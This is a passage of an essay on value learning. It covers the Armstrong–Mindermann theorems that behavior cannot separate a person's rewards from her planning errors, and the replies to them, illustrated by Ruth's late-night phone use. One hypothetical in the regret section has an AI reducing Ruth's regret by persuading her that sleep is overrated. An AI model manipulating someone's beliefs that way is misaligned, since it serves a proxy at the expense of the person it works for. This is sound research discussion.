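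The number may sway him through anchoring, or he may enjoy naming figures close to one he has just heard. He may bid €10 more for milk because he likes it better. He may like dark better but let the words "sweet" and "sour" mislead him. Or he may like dark better but enjoy any chocolate more when somebody calls it sweet. Combining the two explanations of the number with the three of the extra €10 gives six planner-reward pairs that all produce the same bids. Choosing one takes about 2.6 bits of information that the bids do not provide.

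Letting the man choose the number would not settle whether he enjoys naming nearby figures or has an anchoring bias. Someone who enjoys naming nearby figures would pick 0, since he could then enjoy himself and bid low, while a man with an anchoring bias he doesn't know about might pick any number. But if he picks at random, we could still save the enjoyment account by adding that he also enjoys picking at random when asked. This sounds contrived and much more complicated than anchoring, but Armstrong replied that it sounds complicated only because we already assume so much about people, including that they want money and pursue it fairly well. Similarly, Thor may seem a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations until we try to write a program for Thor. And the claim that the man wants whatever he does covers every such addition at once.

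Another reason is that judgments of rationality depend on the history of the minds making them. People largely agree about what counts as a mistake, but an intelligence with a different history might not draw the line in the same place. Armstrong added that the line feels simple to us because we can't turn off our *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and mistakes to others. Seeing a scene also feels simple, but it is very hard to program.

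The last reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that separates preferences from errors, and they have not found one.

The alternative version of the paper had a theorem here instead of a conjecture. It assumed that describing Ruth's policy together with her sensible bias function takes at least 5C bits more than describing the policy alone, where C is a constant like c. The result follows because the degenerate pairs need at most 4C extra bits. The same NIPS reviewer called this a strong assumption without a justification, and thought the 5 looked contrived to make the proof work. The reviewer later found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. But the theorem depends entirely on that assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledged that a simple route from the policy to the bias function would undermine it.

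### The parallel with physics

In a reply focused on this step, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, which holds that the pair people would endorse happens to be the simplest way to generate the policy. Proposition 7 is consistent with this hypothesis. The degenerate pairs are short because each contains the shortest program for the policy. If that program works by feeding Ruth's real wants into her real planner, then each degenerate pair contains the right answer plus extra code, and a search from the shortest program to the longest would find the right answer first. Kokotajlo suspected that the hypothesis was false, but thought the paper offered very weak evidence against it.

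He thought the reasons given for the conjecture didn't support it. Human biases are intricate, but so is the policy that a messy brain produces in a varied world, and the conjecture requires the biases to be more complex than the policy. Something can also contain more information without being more complex. "Twenty nines" is shorter than the number written out in digits, yet it also contains the spelling of "nine", which the digits don't. Similarly, every program that outputs Ruth's policy contains more information than the policy does, because it also specifies one of the many ways of producing it. This includes the shortest such program, whose length is by definition the complexity of the policy.

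His broader objection was that the same reasoning would show that the razor can't find the laws of physics, which most people would be reluctant to accept. Physicists explain the history of the world, E, by laws L acting on initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This also has degenerate solutions. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a law that makes E happen regardless, or they could be the whole of E, with laws that do nothing. Each solution is only slightly longer than the simplest program for E, and physicists have been looking for the true laws for centuries without finishing.

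Kokotajlo argued that a degenerate physics can do harm even though it predicts the same events, because we also use laws to find out what would have happened otherwise. To see what would have followed if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet, we change the conditions, keep the laws, and run the world forward. With the empty void and the law that E happens, the change makes no difference, so we would conclude that posting the codes would have been fine.

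Armstrong replied that the two cases differ. Physicists try to predict what happens in actual and hypothetical situations. The equivalent for Ruth is learning her policy, which already covers every situation. Separating that policy into wants and mistakes is a further step. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists would finish their work, but we would still have to decide what Ruth wants.

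He also supported the point about information with an analogy to compressed files. One file unpacks to a large picture and a blank one. Another unpacks to the same large picture and a second that is large and detailed. If the detailed picture is at least partly independent of the first, the second file must be bigger. The first picture represents the policy, and the second represents the bias function. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what is in dispute, since on his hypothesis the bias function might be easy to derive from the policy. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but said that the claim needed support and that the failure so far to find a simple derivation was evidence against it.

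Another participant in the discussion pointed out what seems to me the most important difference between physics and value learning, though neither of the main parties took it up. A law of physics maps one state of the world to the next, and the history of the world contains an enormous number of examples of this. A program is therefore much shorter if it states the law once and uses it everywhere. Ruth's planner maps a whole reward function to a whole policy, and we see only one output and never any input. Stating the planner separately from the reward therefore doesn't necessarily make the program shorter.

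Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted the hypothesis for a related reason. He wrote that he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behavior. If they don't, there is no reason to expect the shortest program for their behavior to contain one. He also argued that any policy has a very large number, N, of decompositions about as complex as the right one, so the right one has roughly a one in N chance of being the simplest. Kokotajlo replied that applying Occam's razor isn't a random choice among theories of roughly equal complexity. If we add a pointless twist to a theory T, the result is about as complex as T, but the razor always favors T.

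That reply works for theories with a twist added, but Shah's point about how people work is harder to answer. Kokotajlo made a similar point himself. He expected that a mature science of the mind would explain behavior in terms of many components, and that people would then have to debate which components an AI should serve and which it should improve on. He didn't think simplicity would resolve that debate.

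### How much rests on the conjecture

Suppose, though, that Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, and the simplest program for Ruth's behavior does run her planner on her wants. By Proposition 7, the degenerate accounts, on which she wants whatever she does or wants nothing, are still at most 2c bits longer. A rule that picks only the shortest program would choose correctly, but by a narrow margin. If the rule instead spread credence over all the programs according to their length, it would keep giving the degenerate accounts noticeable weight, and no further observation of Ruth would reduce it.

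The reversed account is worse, because T and T* are not a good model for it. We can get either account from the other by adding minus signs, so neither is the plain theory with a twist. An AI that gives credence w to R and the rest to −R expects a policy worth V under R to be worth

wV − (1 − w)V = (2w − 1)V

If w is a half, every policy looks equally good. If the language makes the reversed account three bits longer, the odds are eight to one in favor of R, and the AI maximizes R without reservation. If another reasonable language makes it three bits shorter, the AI maximizes −R and does Ruth as much harm as it can. Proposition 8 limits the difference in length but doesn't determine which account is shorter.

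Kokotajlo objected that if the razor can't distinguish a pair from its reversal, it should also fail to distinguish any theory from an inverted version in which the changes cancel out. It probably does fail to. In physics, that failure is as harmless as the invisible angels, as long as the inversion also leaves the predictions about launch codes unchanged. But a value learner acts on one half of the pair without the other, so Proposition 8 remains an obstacle whether or not Conjecture 9 is true.

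Armstrong remarked that two bits of extra information would eliminate all the degenerate pairs, but others nearly as bad would take their place. He thought that by the time we had excluded those too, we would have defined the right pair by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a suggestion that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex, which excludes the standard degenerate pairs because one half of each is trivial. But an absurd account can still meet this requirement by dividing Ruth's situations into two groups. For example, it could say that on even dates she wants nothing and acts automatically, and on odd dates she wants whatever she does. The complexity can then be split between the planner and the reward function in any proportion.

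In ordinary life we seem to judge motives by simplicity. Kokotajlo's example is a man who says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously, and gives to charities that achieve nothing. We could say that he cares and add a separate excuse for each failing, or we could say that he wants people to think he cares, which explains everything at once. Many of us would accept the second, simpler explanation. But both explanations assume that he has ordinary motives. A third explanation, that he wants to do exactly what he does, competes with both, and we exclude it without noticing.

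### Penalizing slow programs

Program length alone may be the wrong measure of simplicity. Kokotajlo worried that some very short program might generate a person's behavior in a way that has nothing to do with the person. For example, a universe with simple laws might eventually produce beings who simulate ours and write out the person's whole policy. A program could run that universe until the policy appears and then read it off. The program would be short but would take an extremely long time to run. He thought a *speed prior*, which also penalizes running time, might suit a finite mind better.

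Armstrong and Mindermann test two such measures in an appendix. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, and the other adds the running time itself:

Kt = length + log(time)

KT = length + time

The account on which Ruth wants nothing runs about as fast as her policy, so a speed penalty doesn't count against it. The greedy account looks slower. To choose an action, the greedy planner looks up the reward of every possible action, and each lookup runs the whole policy to see whether Ruth would take that action. With a thousand possible actions, it runs her policy a thousand times. This adds only about ten bits under Kt, but the penalty under KT could be very large.

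The planner can avoid this by reading the reward function's source code instead of just calling it. It checks whether the code has the form "1 if this is what the policy does, 0 otherwise". If so, it runs the policy once and returns the answer. This gives the same result as before with almost no extra computation, and the same trick works for the reversed greedy pair. By Proposition 10, the degenerate pairs remain close to minimal under both measures, provided that planners may read code this way.

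Kokotajlo accepted that the proved part of the argument carries over to speed priors but questioned the conjecture, since the endorsed pair might be the fastest short way to produce human behavior. Shah felt no better about a speed prior than about an ordinary simplicity prior. Even if the endorsed pair is the fastest, its advantage is small, because anyone who finds a short, fast program for Ruth can put a short, fast wrapper around it.

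### Simplicity with assumptions about the planner

Later work makes simplicity more useful by restricting the planner. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as goal-directed to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimizing some goal predicts its behavior well, and adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning that assumes noisy rationality. It also describes earlier work by Orseau and colleagues (2018), who put a simplicity prior on goals and fixed the planner as *ε-greedy*, meaning that it acts at random a small fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the best action. Each goal then makes its own predictions, so the prior can help choose between goals. But like noisy rationality, this planner makes it extremely unlikely that a person would make the same mistake every night. No plausible difference in simplicity could outweigh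 that, so the method would conclude that she loves her phone.

Kosoy rejects the conclusion of Armstrong and Mindermann more directly. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* grants that we can credit any policy with the goal of following that policy exactly, but argues that behavior can still reveal an agent's goal. In an earlier sketch, Kosoy proposed comparing the complexity of a goal with the complexity of the policies that achieve it, counting both program length and computation. The rules of chess and the aim of winning fit on a page, but any program that plays strongly on limited hardware is much longer or needs a great deal of computation. If every policy that achieves a goal as well as the agent does is far more complex than the goal and the agent's beliefs combined, we have good grounds for attributing that goal to the agent. This excludes the reward for doing whatever Ruth does, which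 is about as complex as her policy. It also excludes the zero reward, since even the simplest policy does equally well by it.

It succeeds because it counts only goals that the agent achieves well, which is an assumption about the planner. That assumption is reasonable for a chess player, but for Ruth at one in the morning it presupposes the answer we are looking for, unless her sleep is part of some larger goal that she pursues skillfully. Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals in this sense, but later thought that the formal statement was probably false and that another version might hold.

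People may also lack goals of the required kind. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a forum essay with a similar measure, suggests that a list of evolved habits may describe human choices about as briefly as any utility function. In that case, human behavior would show little purpose by that measure.

Some researchers doubt that there is a single right goal to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what a mouse wants when it runs towards a piece of cheese. It might want this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and adding a condition makes any of these goals more specific. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. A simplicity prior would give more weight to the goal with fewer conditions, but people's wishes often have exceptions. Ruth, for example, may want eight hours of sleep except on New Year's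 Eve. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical study of when we may treat a system as an agent, also assumes that the system's outward behavior generally allows many such interpretations.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) considers what to do when several theories fit the data, and finds no evident reason why picking the simplest should lead to good choices. It quotes a 2025 defense of the razor by Sterkenburg, who uses statistical learning theory to justify it without assuming that the truth is simple. But that kind of defense concerns learning from data, and the AI already has all of Ruth's behavioral data, so better learning can't favor any of the remaining accounts.

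The newest guarantees for learning preferences from imperfect behavior come from assumptions about the person instead. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who start out making mistakes and improve with practice. It assumes either that the person's average shortfall against the best strategy shrinks towards zero, or that the person's behavior approaches that of an ideal noisily rational agent. Under these assumptions, it proves guarantees for some learning methods and proves that no guarantee is possible in other cases. The model could fit a new driver or someone learning a game, but it would not fit Ruth if for ten years she has wanted to sleep and still scrolled until one.

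## Does it follow that the worst-case problem cannot be solved?

Ruth's behavior fits any reward function, and a preference for simple explanations doesn't pick out the right one. It seems to follow that no method can learn the values of every possible human. It does follow, but only from four premises taken together:

1. The only evidence about a person is their behavior, meaning their whole policy.
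2. The class of humans for whom the method must work contains every planner-reward pair.
3. To succeed, a method must recover the person's true reward function or achieve low regret by it.
4. Each person has a true reward function, and it goes beyond what their behavior determines.

The proof needs two people with the same policy. One is Ruth, who wants to sleep and gives in to her phone. The other, Nora, fits the rival account of Ruth: she loves her evenings on the phone and complains about them only to sound responsible. Suppose that Nora does and says exactly what Ruth does in every possible situation. Then:

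- Any method receives the same policy for both women, so it gives the same answer for both.
- Their true reward functions differ, so that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

Aiming for low regret doesn't help either. Whenever a night suits one of the women, the other loses a point, just as happens with a reward function and its negative in the proof of the regret bound.

Building in a good guess, such as trusting what people say in the morning, doesn't solve the problem either, because the class contains both women. An assumption about people helps only if it lets us exclude someone from the class.

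Each proposal for learning values anyway gives up one of the premises. Some narrow the class of humans considered by relying on assumptions about human rationality, errors that everyone shares, or people's skill at reading one another. Others use interventions to try to get evidence that ordinary behavior doesn't provide. Learning from reflection treats a person's considered conclusions as the standard, so there is no separate true reward to learn. Other proposals give up the requirement of low regret and aim for an AI that acts safely while values stay partly unknown.

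### Which humans may the breaker choose?

In the game between builder and breaker, the class of humans consists of the people the breaker may describe. Christiano and colleagues allow the breaker a wide range of cases. One of their test cases is an AI that reasons entirely with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. They concede that a real AI would reason in a messier way, but because the case "isn't logically inconsistent or physically impossible", a training strategy is not allowed to fail in it, however unlikely it is.

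The hardest person for a builder to deal with is one who always acts against their own values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses this possibility to illustrate how hard it is to learn people's biases without assuming some limit on the errors they can make. We can call such a person Vera. In the reversed account of Ruth, she hates everything she does, and Vera is a separate woman for whom that account is true.

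Vera is mathematically possible, since her planner and reward function are both well defined. Her behavior is physically possible because it is the same as Ruth's. Natural selection would not have removed her ancestors either, because they would have eaten, run from lions and looked after their children like everyone else, even though they hated doing so.

Any objection to Vera therefore has to rest on what it means to want something. One view is that part of wanting something is being inclined to pursue it, at least sometimes. On that view, Vera is impossible by definition, so the breaker can't use her. This seems right to many people, but it is a claim about what counts as a value, and no observation of Vera could support it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative*.

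Whether the problem can be solved also depends on the physical details. Suppose Vera's brain works out how to get what she wants, and then a crossed connection makes her do the opposite. This is odd but possible, and someone who examined her brain might find the crossed connection. In that case she is a problem only for methods that look only at behavior. Suppose instead that her brain and surroundings match Ruth's atom for atom. If what people want depends only on physical facts, then Vera and Ruth want the same things. They are then one possible person described in two ways, and at most one description is true.

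The same reasoning applies to Nora. For the proof to work, she must be a different possible person from Ruth, so something inside her must be different. This is conceivable, since two programs can work differently and still give the same output for every input. But Nora also has to behave as Ruth would after a week of patient argument, and when a friend she trusts promises to tell nobody. If she enjoys her phone, she must never reveal it in any situation. She would be a very strange woman, but under the rules of Christiano and colleagues, the builder can't dismiss a case for being strange.

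Suppose the builder persuades us that nobody like Nora is possible, because any difference in what two people want would show up in some situation. Then every policy goes with exactly one reward function, and a method that used the rule connecting them would succeed for everyone, so the worst-case problem would have a solution. But we would still have to find the rule, and by Theorem 1 watching people act would not eliminate any of the candidates. Even Ruth's small world, with four policies and sixteen reward functions, allows 16⁴, or 65,536, candidate rules.

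Christiano's rules in *My research methodology* give the builder more freedom. He keeps even exotic failure stories until they contradict clear assumptions about reality. If all his algorithms look doomed, he reviews the stories and may add an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, then discard every story that violates it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with well-behaved AI could copy whatever strategy a badly behaved AI used to gain influence. A builder could likewise assume that nobody always acts against their own values, and the breaker could then no longer use Vera.

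But Christiano wants anyone who relies on such an assumption to state it and to explain precisely why a story's lack of realism excuses the failure. Experience could support or undermine the strategy-stealing assumption, but not the assumption about Vera, because she does whatever Ruth does. Christiano also expected a general explanation of failure to show which extra *empirical* assumptions any working approach needs, whereas for values the theorems show that normative ones are needed.

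Excluding Vera would also do little to help the builder, because the breaker can still win with Ruth and Nora. Neither of them always acts against her values. Nora acts on hers every night, and Ruth acts on hers when her phone is out of reach.

### Is there a fact about what Ruth really wants?

Nora and Ruth are a problem only if each has a true reward function that her behavior does not determine. Armstrong doubts that they do, although he proved the theorems. In his exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, he wrote that splitting a person into a planner and a reward function is an *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a thing's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Dennett uses the stance to predict what people will do, while Armstrong uses it to extract preferences that an AI can satisfy. Armstrong thinks that in both cases we choose to describe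 the person this way, and that the division is not a natural fact about the world. Kokotajlo was inclined to agree but was less sure.

Economists have had a similar argument about human error. Many treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without the mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach assumes a rational agent with true preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes the errors, and argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe in this inner agent. In the terms used here, the inner agent supplies the reward function, and the shell is the part of the planner that goes wrong.

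In one of their examples, students who could choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had just received the same mug, and could sell it, valued it at $7.12. The second group was thinking about losing a mug and the first about gaining one, which is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

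The Allais paradox poses the same difficulty with gambles. In one choice, you can have $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another, you can have an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. If u is the value they put on each outcome, in millions of dollars, their choices imply

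0.11 u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.01 u(0)

0.11 u(0.5) < 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.01 u(0)

which can't both be true. Standard decision theory requires them to change one of the choices, but leaves open which one. People don't agree about it either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. They conclude that anyone who divides a person into wants and mistakes adds information about their own culture, their personality and even how somebody put the question to them.

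Infante and colleagues' fullest argument concerns Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. If Joe has a true preference, SuperReasoner ought to reveal it by choosing the same food wherever it is placed. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But no known principle of reasoning determines how to weigh health against enjoyment, so he may conclude that neither option is better. He still feels Joe's pull towards whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. If we insisted that a rational person must rank the two, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

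A defender of the inner agent could try to locate it in the brain. Psychologists often distinguish a fast, automatic system from a slow, reflective one, and perhaps the slow system has the true preferences. Infante and colleagues reply that the reflective system evolved later, as an addition to the automatic one. There is no obvious reason to expect this addition to have a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own.

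They accept that some choices are mistakes, such as paying more than necessary when several suppliers sell exactly the same energy at different prices. They also think a model with two systems may be reasonable for a drug user who keeps trying to quit and failing. Ruth, who complains every morning, is more like that drug user than like Joe.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose views Infante and colleagues had criticized, replied with a similar case. A woman cares about her health but occasionally goes on sugar binges, and she regrets each one immediately. Hausman thought it uncontroversial that she would not binge if she were fully rational, and that we can say so without assuming there is an agent inside her. Infante and colleagues answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), acknowledging that he did not fully endorse the approach they had attacked but not accepting his defense. A later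 paper, *The econ within or the econ above*, tries to supply what Hausman left out. It defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes were consistent with one another, whatever goes on in her head.

That definition removes the inner agent, but a person can usually become consistent in more than one way. The woman with the sugar binges could give them up, or she could stop regretting them. We favor the first because we trust her regret more than her appetite, and the theorems concern that sort of judgment. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreements among economists to a similar choice between axioms. Some economists require that what is good for a person stay the same no matter how the options are presented, and others rely on consumer sovereignty.

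Other writers doubt that a reward function is the right thing to look for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a single number for each outcome can't fully capture. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) doesn't include maximization among its basic mechanisms. Instead, people learn from those around them what is appropriate, and their preferences result from that learning. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows formally that if we force a fully rational person to choose between options she can't compare, her answers look like those of someone who makes random errors. Some of what we model as irrationality in the planner may therefore come from our insistence on ranking all options on a single scale.

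There is also evidence on the other side. Neuroscientists have recorded cells in monkeys' brains that fire more when the animal is offered a drink it values more. But the researchers worked out how much a monkey valued each drink from its choices, so the cells can't easily show that a choice was a mistake. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people in economic games weigh their own interests against those of others, concludes that the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice in fine detail. But the study recovers values only by assuming a model of how people get from values to choices, which amounts to assuming a planner.

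Even if brains do contain values, they may not contain every answer that ambitious value learning requires. In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding (2018) argues that someone with near-perfect information about your brain would still have to guess what you would prefer in a moral dilemma, because small changes in the brain can alter the answer. He compares us with our ancestors of ten million years ago, whose preferences don't determine whether to colonize space.

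I think the premises about evidence and about true rewards are in tension. People who think that values are real features of the brain have good reason to accept that Ruth and Nora differ, but also to look inside the brain instead of relying on behavior. People like Armstrong, who think we impose the division ourselves, can't say that a method has missed the truth about Nora. The argument applies in full only to someone who believes there are hidden facts about values and whose only evidence is behavior. An AI company might well be in that position, since it could have years of records of what its customers do and no usable information about their brains.

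If Armstrong is right, the builder's task still isn't easy. Nobody could prove that the AI was right or wrong to lock Ruth's phone, and Ruth would have to live with the result. The builder would have to decide whose judgment about her should count, rather than find out what she wants.

### Who draws the strong conclusion

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that people can't fully control advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he reasons that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving a sub-problem known to be unsolvable, and he collects impossibility results from fields including physics and voting theory. He quotes Armstrong and Mindermann at length as evidence from AI safety research, though he presents that research as weaker than a conclusive proof. A 2022 journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*,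 reaches the same conclusion.

The theorems support Yampolskiy less than this suggests. He borrows a distinction from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky between two meanings of "impossible". It can mean that something has been proved impossible given certain axioms, or merely that the speaker can't see how to do it. Learning values from behavior is impossible in the first sense, but only given the four premises. One of the passages he quotes goes on to explain that we need normative assumptions to address the problem. Controlling an AI also may not require solving this sub-problem, since an AI could accept Ruth's corrections without knowing her values.

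Yampolskiy also cites Alexey Turchin's view that human values don't exist as stable, coherent objects. That may be another reason for pessimism, but it can't strengthen the argument from the theorems, because if Ruth has no true reward function, no method can fail by getting it wrong.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a different impossibility argument, by the philosopher Marcus Arvan. Any finite record of a language model's behavior fits one aligned function and infinitely many misaligned ones, so in Arvan's view we can never establish that a model will stay aligned. His argument is about the difficulty of predicting a model's future behavior from its past behavior. An AI that already has Ruth's whole policy doesn't face this difficulty with her. Smart and colleagues also read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that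 most never define values, so most of this research leaves open whether a true reward function exists.

Armstrong and Mindermann draw a much milder conclusion than Yampolskiy. They write that current methods of inverse reinforcement learning can never establish a reasonable reward function for a human, however powerful the methods become. But they see "no reason for despair", because there is a large space between noisy rationality, which assumes too much about people, and simplicity, which assumes too little. They hope that a few modest assumptions about planners and rewards will be enough to learn the rest from data.

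This hope is consistent with the proof about Ruth and Nora because it drops the premise that the method must work for every planner-reward pair. A method that trusts what people say at breakfast would serve Ruth well, but it would wrongly lock Nora's phone every night for the rest of her life. Whoever builds it has to decide either that nobody is like Nora or that so few people are that the mistake is acceptable.

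## What must be assumed about people before behavior reveals their values?

If we trusted what Ruth says at breakfast, we would know what to do about her phone, but nothing she does can show that we should trust it. That trust is therefore a *normative assumption*, like the claim that nobody always acts against their own values. Armstrong's 2017 essay *Normative assumptions* defines the term as a premise that favors one planner-reward pair over another when both produce the same policy, so that p(R) = p′(R′).

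Observation can't supply such a premise, because the two pairs give every possible observation the same probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them never change:

P(p, R | data) / P(p′, R′ | data) = P(p, R) / P(p′, R′)

Suppose we think it equally likely that Ruth wants sleep or that she loves her phone. If we assume her morning complaints are sincere nine times in ten, the odds become nine to one that she wants sleep. Someone who assumes they are sincere one time in ten gets nine to one for the phone. Nothing Ruth does will show which assumption is right.

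Armstrong concludes that a normative assumption is part of the definition of a person's reward function, not a way of finding one that already existed. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he imagines a superintelligent AI that has all the world's video feeds and social science, predicts people perfectly, and still concludes that they are fully rational, and he writes that the AI "would not be wrong."

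### What each assumption rules out

The usual assumption, that people are roughly rational, leads us to infer R_phone for Ruth. Her behavior can't show that this assumption is wrong, because if rewards can be anything, some rewards will always make it fit. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs such rewards by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This works equally well for an addict or a chess champion. If Ruth scrolled 19 nights in 20, scrolling would get log 0.95, about −0.05, and sleeping would get log 0.05, about −3. A noisily rational person with these rewards would scroll exactly 19 nights in 20.

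If we allow only simple reward functions, we can test the assumption that people are roughly rational, and it fails. People bid more for chocolate after hearing a large number, and they do so too regularly for random mistakes to explain. If they are roughly rational, they must really want to pay more after hearing the number, which almost nobody believes.

The first assumption Armstrong proposes is that expressed regret is accurate. He imagines someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says she is happy after getting the sword and unhappy after getting the iPhone. Without any assumption, her remarks might be sounds she enjoys making. If her regret is accurate, she values the sword more. But it is still possible, though odd, that she wants the sword, also wants to lie about it, and fails at the lie every time. To exclude this, Armstrong lets her take steps to get the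 sword. If she goes after the sword and then says she is pleased, one rational planner explains both. A planner that is competent at getting swords but incompetent at lying is more complicated, so a simplicity prior can favor the first explanation.

This remedy does less for Ruth, because her actions contradict her words. The regret assumption leaves two of the five accounts of her. In one, she wants sleep and gives in. In the other, she hates whatever she does, so she wants to sleep, and she wants to say she had a nice evening but says the opposite. In her small world, "always does the opposite of what she wants" is the simpler planner. The rest of her life, most of which she expresses no regret about, would count against that planner only if we also assume that silence means satisfaction.

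We could also assume that people's choices show their values better when they are rested and unhurried than when they are tired or tempted. Ruth's only calm choice in the table is what to say in the morning, so we could infer from this assumption that she values saying it, but not whether she means it.

| Account of Ruth | Roughly rational | Regret marks a mistake | Calm choices show values |
|---|---|---|---|
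| Wants nothing | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Wants whatever she does | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| Hates whatever she does | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Wants sleep, gives in | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| The reversal of that | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

If we assume that both her regret and her calm choices reflect her values, only the account most people would give fits. If we also assume that she is roughly rational while in bed, no account fits. So we can't just add plausible assumptions until one reward function is left. Somebody has to decide where each assumption applies and which to drop when they conflict.

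That is hard even for regret alone. Armstrong asks whether the person is speaking privately or to a beloved but formal relative who has just given them the present. A reader of his essay imagined a "hyperregret disorder", in which someone regrets every choice, so their regret carries no information. Armstrong also warned that an AI using only this assumption could end up just minimizing regret. Such an AI could reduce Ruth's regret by persuading her that sleep is overrated.

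His sequel, also called *Normative assumptions*, argues that simply asking people about their values isn't enough because they lie, mislead and misjudge themselves. We could train an AI to spot lies and biases from labeled examples, but the labels would then contain the normative assumption. We could instead ask Ruth whether her breakfast remarks are generally sincere, but this moves the assumption up a level, to her judgment of her own remarks. Trusting what she would conclude after long reflection moves it up further.

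Calm choices don't always reflect a person's values, and choices made under pressure sometimes do. A man might calmly sign up for a five o'clock run just to impress his colleagues, while a shy woman might dance only when friends drag her onto the floor, and be glad they did. We could use a heart monitor to detect when someone is calm, but not to establish that calm choices are the ones that reveal values.

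### How much must we assume?

Two bits of information exclude the three degenerate accounts. Knowing that Ruth gets some things wrong excludes the two in which she never makes a mistake, and knowing that she gets some things right excludes the third, in which she makes only mistakes.

But on another account, Ruth wants whatever she does, except that she once burned her toast and minded. This account satisfies both statements and is only slightly longer than the degenerate one. If we add that she makes a mistake at least once a week, the closest account that still fits is that she wants whatever she does except on Tuesdays. Each new condition leaves another absurd account that is only slightly longer.

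Even if we assume that people usually do what they value, their behavior can leave many possibilities open. Suppose Ruth faces a hundred situations with two options each, and we know what she does in all of them. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible patterns of preference. If we assume that she does what she values in at least ninety of the situations, about 19 trillion patterns remain, and choosing among them would take about 44 more yes-or-no answers.

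A good rule could replace most of those answers. "She goes wrong when her phone is within reach after eleven" covers every such night. If a few rules like this describe human error, the total might be small, as Armstrong and Mindermann hoped. Armstrong later suggested that if an AI already understands human concepts, it might be enough to ask it to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. That instruction fits in one sentence, though a reader wondered whether a human given it would draw the right assumptions. The two prices for the coffee mug suggest a limit, since psychologists found the inconsistency without settling which price was the mistake.

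### Looking for preferences inside the head

Armstrong discussed a fuller proposal, from his research agenda, on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He starts from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons people make in their mental models between two situations that differ in one respect, such as "I'd rather be rested tomorrow than tired." He chooses to count these comparisons as preferences and grants that nothing in the universe forces him to. Partial preferences are features of the brain's inner workings, so two people with the same policy could have different ones. The theorems about behavior therefore don't rule out his method.

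In Armstrong's proposal, the AI would find partial preferences by asking hypothetical questions short enough not to change what the person wants. It would group similar answers, extend them to new situations, weight them by strength and add them up. Armstrong expects most contradictions to end in compromise. An altruist with murderous tendencies, for example, could combine charity work with aggressive online games. Preferences about preferences adjust the weights, so Ruth's wish to be less attached to her phone would make her wish to scroll count for less. Answers about bizarre situations also count for less, because people's concepts may break down there. The result is a single utility function, which Armstrong wants because he expects it to stay stable when an AI modifies itself. He gave this route at least a 10% chance of being possible.

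*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic to the plan but argues that its early steps hide much of the difficulty. To extract a comparison and the mental model behind it, an AI may already need to interpret people much as we do. The essay is even more doubtful about people's preferences for how to combine their preferences, since people often endorse principles that would be disastrous if an AI applied them. It also objects to designing so many parts by hand, because large models with a lot of computing power outperformed hand-designed features in image recognition.

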